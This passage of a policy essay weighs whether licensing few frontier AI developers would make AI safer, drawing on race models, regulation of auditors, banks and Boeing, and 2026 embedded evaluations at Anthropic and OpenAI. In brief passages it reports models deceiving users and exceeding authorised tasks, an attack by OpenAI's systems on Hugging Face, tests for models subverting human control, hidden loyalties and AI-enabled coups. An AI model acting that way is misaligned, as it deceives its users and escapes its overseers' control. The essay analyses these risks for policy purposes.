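The model also gives less support to entrenchment than the table suggests. When everyone knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.4 ahead of a fully hostile second team (e = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.4 and has a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster. Removing the teams in third, fourth and fifth place would not change that risk. Fewer teams are safer in the table only because the top two of a small random group tend to be farther apart. A license fee would mostly stop low-budget challengers rather than remove developers at random, so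 the two leaders would be as close to each other as before.

A licensing requirement could make the leading developer more careful by slowing the company in second place. It could also keep a low-cost challenger from becoming a close second later, though nobody could observe that benefit.

### What later models changed

In the original model, the smallest lead guarantees victory and only the winner can cause a disaster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes both assumptions in a model of countries developing a dangerous military technology. It finds that races are usually less dangerous when a small lead does not settle the outcome. In such races, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, because competitors may discover that they are far apart and stop trying so hard. But races are more dangerous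 when the loser can also cause the disaster. This condition fits AI, since both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models misbehaved in 2026, and at least one of those companies was not in the lead.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

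Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and giving the remaining firms enough support to pursue both safety and new capabilities, which is close to an argument for deliberately entrenching those firms. Bueno de Mesquita added that a firm may want industry-wide rules because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore ask for regulation even if they wanted neither to exclude challengers nor to serve the public at their own expense.

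Few experiments have tested how people behave in such a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. That chance could reach at most 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

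Players often chose unsafe development even when the setback risk could reach 90 percent. In the tests the researchers had planned, unsafe choices did not differ significantly between the 60 and 90 percent groups, and a player's general attitude to risk did not significantly predict them. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. These patterns need to be tested again because the experiment wasn't designed to detect them. Every race had two players, so the experiment can't show whether races with more players would have been worse, but it suggests that two are enough for people to take large risks.

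The experiment's result also conflicts with some theory about competitors who are behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competing countries, a country that is behind and not very capable avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Keeping challengers weak makes them less dangerous if AI companies behave like those countries, but a license that holds challengers back while leaving them in the race could make them more reckless if they behave like the players in the experiment.

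### Auditors, rating agencies and banks

After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required auditors of public companies to register with a new regulator, which began inspecting them in 2003. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 public clients left the market. They were more likely than those that stayed to have avoided reviews by other accountants or broken the new regulator's rules, and they had worse results when inspected. The auditors that replaced them were more likely to warn that a client might not survive, which DeFond and Lennox took as a sign of better auditing.

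Fargher, Jiang and Yu, in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, checked this with two other measures: how much a client's reported profit depended on its managers' accounting estimates, and how often clients later had to correct their accounts. By these measures, the auditors that left were no worse than small auditors that stayed. Both findings could be right, because an auditor can avoid inspections and still have honest clients.

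If DeFond and Lennox are right, audits improved because inspections drove out auditors who did poor work and better ones took over their clients, not because competition weakened. An AI license could improve safety in the same way if its tests stopped careless developers, but a high fee would stop developers who couldn't afford it, whether they were careless or not.

Credit ratings provide more direct evidence on competition. Borrowers usually pay the agency that rates them, so an agency can win business by giving generous ratings. Moody's and S&P had long dominated the industry when a third agency, Fitch, gained a substantial share. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Those ratings also became worse at predicting default and less closely matched the interest rates investors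 demanded.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined Fitch's effect on corporate bond ratings. Fitch's market share varied by industry, and industries might also differ in other ways that affect ratings. After accounting for this, they found no connection between Fitch's share and ratings. Results for government debt are mixed too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a fourth agency, gained share.

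Competition is probably more likely to lower standards among the FRONTIER Act's private evaluators, who could win business by being lenient, than among AI developers. A business that buys an AI model wants it to follow instructions and protect private data, so competition rewards those kinds of safety. But few customers will pay more to reduce the chance that a stranger uses the model to attack a power grid.

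Economists have studied competition and risk most thoroughly in banking. Michael Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) argued that American banks took more risk when competition reduced the value of their future profits, because they then had less to lose by failing. Suppose a gamble earns a bank $20 million nine times out of ten and bankrupts it the other time. The average gain is $18 million. If the bank's future profits are worth $300 million, the average loss is $30 million, so it refuses. If competition has reduced them to $100 million, the average loss is only $10 million, so it accepts.

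John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló argued the opposite in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005). Banks with little competition charge higher interest, so borrowers take on riskier projects to pay it, and more of them default. David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo (2010) pointed out that higher interest also gives a bank more income to cover its losses. In their model, the entry of new banks makes banks safer in a very concentrated market but more likely to fail in an already competitive one.

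Evidence from banking in different countries supports parts of both arguments. Thorsten Beck, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine (2006) compared 69 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that banking crises were less likely where a few banks dominated, but that rules restricting competition were associated with more crises. How a market became concentrated therefore seems to matter, and concentration that comes from keeping competitors out seems less likely to make the market safer.

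Keeley's argument could apply to AI, since a developer with secure profits has more to lose from an accident. But the developer would have less reason to take care if it expected the government to rescue it, and a government that relied on two or three developers would find it hard to let one fail.

### What would be lost with fewer developers

Competing developers can check each other's work. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's public models. A company whose model does badly in such tests may lose customers to a competitor. If only one developer were licensed, it would have no peer to test its models, and its customers could not switch to a competitor.

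Fewer developers may also try fewer ways of making AI safe. If each independent approach has a 30 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 83 percent with five approaches and 51 percent with two. This calculation overstates the loss, because one large company can pursue several approaches and developers copy each other's published methods. But a company's managers may drop an idea that another company would have kept funding.

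Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, argue that control by a handful of large companies limits innovation and that leading developers have reasons to understate the risks of their models. They blame these incentives on the rush for market share, which makes this a better argument against racing than against having few developers. Several of the researchers work for Martian, a company that directs requests to different AI models and would benefit from a wide choice of them.

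When everyone relies on the same product, a single flaw can affect them all. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals worldwide. Suppose each AI model has a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw in a given year. If all businesses use one model, the chance that they are all affected at once is 10 percent. If they are split equally among five models with independent flaws, that chance falls to one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one model fails rises to 41 percent.

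Whether it is safer to have more models or fewer depends on the harm. For a failure like CrowdStrike's, having several models is safer because most businesses can keep working. If a single flawed model could cause a catastrophe, having more models is more dangerous, unless competition makes each one much less likely to fail.

Models from different companies are less independent than this example assumes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Five frontier developers therefore provide less protection against shared flaws than five fully independent ones would, and losing one would reduce that protection by less.

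### How developers have behaved

Developers have said in writing that their competitors' conduct affects their own precautions. Under its April 2025 safety framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar exception. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards weren't ready. Under the new version, Anthropic commits to delay only if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

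These clauses support the racing argument, though they don't show that any company has weakened its safeguards. OpenAI's exception also depends on what the least careful developer does rather than on the number of developers. Going from five developers to two would make OpenAI less likely to use the exception only if the least careful developer left, and that developer might be a foreign company that the license doesn't cover.

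There is some evidence that companies are hurrying. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to check new models, compared with several months for earlier ones. People familiar with the tests blamed competition, while OpenAI said automation had made the tests more efficient.

OpenAI has also put safety first when it was inconvenient. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI dropped the release while Anthropic was earning more revenue and several other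 developers were close behind, so strong competition doesn't always force a developer to release an unsafe model.

The decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI would accept a large commercial loss for safety. Customers don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so releasing it could also have hurt sales. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

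### Two or three licensed leaders

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compared different numbers of developers directly. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Arriving early improves its chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins them all. A developer will accept another month's delay only if that reduces the danger by at least

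Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. In Gan's example, r is 0.25 percent, κ is 7.5 percent, and π is 0.5 for three developers and 0.6 for two. The required reduction is about 8.3 percent a month for three developers and 5 percent for two. If a single rule set the pace for all of them, they would accept a delay that reduced the danger by only 0.25 percent a month.

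| Situation | Length of the period (months) | Chance of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers racing | 14.6 | 81 |
| Three racing | 18 | 75 |
| Two racing | 27.7 | 53 |
| Three under a common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 | 47 |
| Three under a common rule, no limit on delay | 69 | 6 |

A race between two licensed leaders would be slower than a race among three, but slowing all three by a year would reduce the risk more, without excluding anyone. Requiring each of the three to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent would also lower the risk, to about 54 percent, nearly the same as with two developers. The risk would fall further if developers did not respond to the lower risk by racing faster.

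The 75 percent figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the other settings to illustrate the argument, so these percentages aren't forecasts. If the starting figure is 25 percent instead, the gap between racing and an unlimited common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. September's White House commitment sets no limit on speed, so it isn't a common rule of this kind.

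One developer slowing down alone reduces the risk much less. In Gan's example, if one of three developers slows to the pace of the unlimited common rule, the other two cut capability research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the risk falls only to 57 percent.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when two firms would slow down without any government rule. In their model, safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed g, measured against the fastest possible AI progress, and the danger begins when either firm's AI gets ahead of it. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its competitor's progress lowers them at rate β. The outcome depends on λ, roughly the rate at which disasters happen during a race:

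- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace.
- If λ is between that level and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, racing whatever happens stops being the best response, and they can keep to a safe pace.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Having only two firms therefore doesn't guarantee caution. They slow down because they fear a disaster, and at moderate levels of danger each must also trust the other to slow down.

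Secrecy makes that trust harder. If a firm can hide its most advanced model for a time L, it can gain a lead of L(1 − g) before its competitor notices and responds. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favor revealing progress on unreleased models, for example through outside evaluators. Armstrong and his colleagues found that information usually made a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose their precautions once and can't respond to each other. Frontier developers release models repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can respond to each other is closer to how they compete.

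In September 2026, Amodei called for slowing the development of the most advanced AI. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, soon expressed support. An agreement to slow down would be easier for two or three companies to negotiate and monitor than for ten, which is probably the best safety argument for having few developers. But having so few companies could also make it easier for them to keep prices high together. Gan suggests treating agreements on safety standards and the pace of research separately from those on prices or output, but companies that meet regularly to discuss safety and research could also discuss prices and output.

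Two licensed American leaders would still have Chinese competitors only about three months behind. If both leaders paused for longer than that, they would lose their lead unless those competitors paused too.

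## Whether fewer developers would be easier to oversee

A regulator can catch some of the mistakes companies make if they neglect safety in a race, and three companies seem easier to watch than thirty. With 60 qualified inspectors, a government could post 20 at each of three developers or only two at each of thirty. A larger team that stays for years can learn which safety documents nobody reads and which managers ignore warnings.

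The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant and normally moves them within seven years, so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

Having fewer companies could also make an international agreement easier to check. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up a class of ground-launched missiles. Each country could keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one missile plant in the other, and the inspectors stayed for 13 years. An AI treaty could use the same method if each country had only a few large developers and data centers.

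Inspecting known sites doesn't uncover secret ones, though. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argues that as training gets cheaper, a government would need increasingly intrusive surveillance to catch unlicensed developers. Licensing rules that excluded many companies could leave officials with fewer legal developers to inspect but more illegal ones to look for.

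In the financial crisis of 2008, having few banks to watch helped only where the regulator was strong enough to control them. Canada, where six banks held most of the assets, had no major bank failure. *Why Didn't Canada Have a Banking Crisis in 2008?* (Bordo, Redish and Rockoff, 2011) attributes this largely to the country's few large national banks and single strong regulator. The government also helped by buying C$69 billion of mortgages from lenders. In Iceland, three banks dominated the banking system, and their assets had grown to about nine times the country's yearly output. Iceland's small regulator couldn't keep up, and all three banks failed within about a week.

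### What a regulator loses

When an industry has only a few firms, most of the people who understand its newest products work for them. Officials have to ask those people for explanations and hire from among them, and officials sometimes hope to work for the firms later.

Officials also have fewer firms to compare. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, based on the company's own index. The figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Nobody could have noticed this discrepancy with data from one company. It may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

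Punishing a firm is harder when the country depends on it. Suppose n firms each serve an equal share of customers, and each could serve 10 percent more at short notice. If the government closes one, the share of customers left without a supplier is

1/n − 0.1 × (n − 1)/n

| Firms | Customers of the closed firm (%) | Customers left without a supplier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 45 |
| 3 | 33 | 27 |
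| 5 | 20 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |

A threat to close one firm of ten is believable. A threat to close one of two is not, and both firms know it.

AI developers may be easier to replace than the table suggests, because they use much of their computing power for research. If the five leading American developers each used half of their December 2025 capacity to serve customers, the other four could take over all of OpenAI's customers by diverting about 40 percent of their research computing. The customers would still have to adapt their software.

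### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing and Airbus make nearly all of the world's large passenger jets. Boeing is the only American maker, so the FAA has had decades to get to know it.

The FAA has long authorized people outside the agency, including manufacturers' own engineers, to do certification work on its behalf. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office reported that they did more than 90 percent of the FAA's certification work. The FAA used to choose these engineers at Boeing, and they answered to its officials. Under an arrangement that began in 2009, Boeing chose and managed them. By the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to the unit that acted for the FAA, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

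The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, and let it act on the reading of a single sensor. During development Boeing made the software about four times as powerful, but the FAA engineers assessing its safety didn't learn of the change. Faulty readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

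Investigators found failures at both Boeing and the FAA. An international panel of regulators concluded that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it properly. A House committee reported in September 2020 that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had known about problems and not passed them on. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents perceived possible undue pressure. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the FAA's own specialists.

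After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix it. The FAA still let the plane fly while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the plane before the United States did. Foreign regulators therefore provided some of the independence that the FAA lacked, though they had relied on the FAA's original approval of the plane.

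Congress changed the system in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf and to assign FAA advisers to those employees. The law also barred the FAA from delegating the assessment of a critical system until FAA staff had checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots would react. Managers were prohibited from interfering with employees doing FAA work. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law found that Boeing had reorganized the unit to make retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate against employees in it.

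The FAA's strongest sanctions have been restrictions on Boeing's planes. It grounded the MAX for 20 months, which cost the company around $20 billion. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024, the FAA limited production to 38 a month and didn't raise the limit until October 2025. Prosecutors were much more lenient. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution for deceiving the FAA, but only $244 million was a criminal penalty, and most of the rest was compensation for airlines. Prosecutors later said Boeing had broken the agreement, and it agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. In 2025 prosecutors dropped the case in return for more payments and safety spending.

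Boeing's importance also helped it in Congress. The 2020 law would have required new cockpit alerts on any plane the FAA had not certified by the end of 2022. Boeing's chief executive said the company might cancel its largest MAX if it had to comply. Congress removed the deadline that December, in exchange for smaller safety improvements. Airlines could not easily have switched to Airbus, because it had already sold its comparable planes years ahead.

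Having too few manufacturers probably doesn't explain all of this. In 1972, when the United States had three makers of large jets, a cargo door came off a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 in flight. The head of the FAA accepted the company's informal promise to fix the doors instead of ordering the repair. Another DC-10 lost its door near Paris in 1974, and 346 people died, as many as in the two MAX crashes combined. The FAA acted more forcefully in 1979, grounding the DC-10 for about five weeks after a crash in Chicago.

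Flying also became far safer as the industry consolidated. American passenger airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person. Flying can therefore be very safe when regulators oversee only a few manufacturers. But plane crashes are public and investigators can usually find the cause, whereas an AI developer's worst mistake might stay hidden inside the company for months.

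### Banks too important to fail

Dario Amodei compared outside evaluators at AI companies with bank supervisors who work alongside employees. In 2012, about 110 government examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase, but none worked at its chief investment office in London, where trades lost the bank about $6 billion that year. Examiners inside a company also need to work in the parts of it that take large risks.

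A regulator may also hesitate to act on what examiners find. In 2012 HSBC admitted that it had failed to stop Mexican drug cartels from laundering at least $881 million. It paid $1.9 billion and avoided prosecution. A congressional staff report later found that Justice Department specialists had recommended charges, but that senior officials feared the effect on the financial system. Eric Holder, then attorney general, told the Senate in 2013 that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute.

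After 2008, governments tried to make large banks safe to close by requiring them to hold extra capital and write plans for their own orderly failure, known as living wills. When Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, Swiss officials had a plan for closing it but considered it too risky to use during a panic, so they arranged for UBS to buy the bank instead. That left Switzerland with one giant bank that would be even harder to close safely.

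Sanctions that limit growth have worked better. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing after employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The restriction lasted until June 2025. Like the limit on Boeing's production, it hurt the company without cutting off its customers, so the Federal Reserve could credibly threaten to keep it in place. A regulator could similarly freeze an AI developer's research computing while letting it serve existing customers.

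### Evaluators inside AI companies in 2026

AI developers began admitting outside evaluators in 2026, though no law required them to. Tests of a finished model come too late to detect some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

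On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace and can require some redactions, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

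Five days later, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and not on the new access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from models pursuing unintended goals had probably been low in July, mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

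Even limited access can expose small errors. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the company had counted a missing response to a staff survey as a negative answer. METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence.

The November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research went deeper. METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, Bot Mutiny reported. They took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could disclose this, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could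 not discuss. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company on December 4, refusing to provide the full report or the missing information because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding the information made METR's work hard for others to verify.

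OpenAI gives its evaluators less access. In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* said that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more information. Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee will get the complete findings.

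Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will check whether models try to subvert human control. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), they can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought Goodfire's role, which mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, looked like contract work.

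| Assessment | Staff and time | What the developer can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, October review | Three named reviewers, using the internal report | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| METR at Anthropic, November assessment | About 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Can request redactions and decline to confirm employees' statements |
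| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Can refuse access, request redactions and block results on internal-only models |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. The complaint matters because, as the case of JPMorgan's examiners shows, a team that sees only what the company selects may never visit the office where things are going wrong.

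Developers can also end the access. OpenAI's pilots have fixed terms, and no American law requires either company to continue. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejected Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also noted that METR works from a research center that hosts some AI company staff, and that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify evaluators with such close social ties. But METR is funded by donations and publishes its conflict-of-interest policy, and its criticisms of Anthropic's reports don't look like those of a captured evaluator.

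Government bodies have more authority but few staff. The UK AI Security Institute, probably the largest of the testing bodies, had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025. In 2024, Congress allotted up to $10 million, which Anthropic now spends in about 75 minutes, to the American center that became CAISI.

Overseeing fewer developers would take fewer evaluators, who are scarce. Putting 110 examiners in each of ten AI companies, the number at JPMorgan, would take 1,100 people who understand frontier AI, while five companies would need 550. At $300,000 each, the 1,100 would cost $330 million a year, less than 0.3 percent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue, so finding them would be harder than paying them. But more staff would not have let METR publish the evidence that Anthropic redacted. A law giving evaluators a right of access would help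 more than removing half of the developers.

Competition has had mixed effects on this access. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping competitors, so a company without competitors could reveal more. But Altman made his promise after Anthropic made a similar one, and a monopolist would not have felt that pressure. Comparing developers also depends on their cooperation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but xAI, the smallest of the five leading American developers, did not.

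Even with full access to a model, a regulator could not be sure how dangerous it is. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control. If so, a regulator needs several groups of researchers to examine the evidence and disagree about it, because a small circle of developers and evaluators who all accept the same tests could easily share the same mistake.

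### Political power

If a government can easily control a few companies, it can use that control for bad purposes as well as good ones. For example, an administration could punish a developer for refusing to help it monitor political opponents, using the kind of power it used against Fable 5 in June.

Having several companies increases the chance that at least one will refuse a government request. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the National Security Agency asked American telephone companies for their customers' calling records without a court order. AT&T cooperated, but Qwest refused. Qwest's refusal showed that a company could decline, though it protected only Qwest's customers.

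*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a more extreme danger. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them, and some coups have failed because soldiers or officials refused. If AI systems could do their work, a head of state or company executive might need very little human help. The paper warns of AI that is openly loyal to one leader, loyalties that developers hide inside models, and a small group having sole access to abilities such as hacking or military planning.

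Licensing only two developers would make such exclusive access more likely, especially if the government combined their work in one secret project. Davidson and his colleagues recommended sharing the strongest capabilities among several institutions that could check one another, and having outsiders inspect models for hidden loyalties. Inspectors would need the kind of access that OpenAI and Anthropic still restrict.

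Companies could also gain political influence without anything like a coup. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* warned that if most people relied on models from a few developers, those companies could influence users' opinions and the limits of acceptable speech. Disclosure rules might expose deliberate bias, but users who disliked what they learned would have fewer alternatives.

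The usual reply is that if powerful AI spreads widely, more people could misuse it, and a group that wanted to seize power would be more likely to get it. This reply is strongest for biological weapons, because one reckless user can cause a catastrophe that other users may be unable to stop. It is weaker for coups, because a group trying to take over has to overcome everyone who can resist, and those people can resist better with comparable AI.

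Congress, the courts and opposition parties could use the strongest models through a developer's servers, with safeguards against dangerous uses, while only four or five companies held the weights. This would limit the spread of dangerous abilities without reserving all the benefits for the president or a chief executive. A developer could still cut off its opponents, so they would need a legal right to access and more than one possible supplier.
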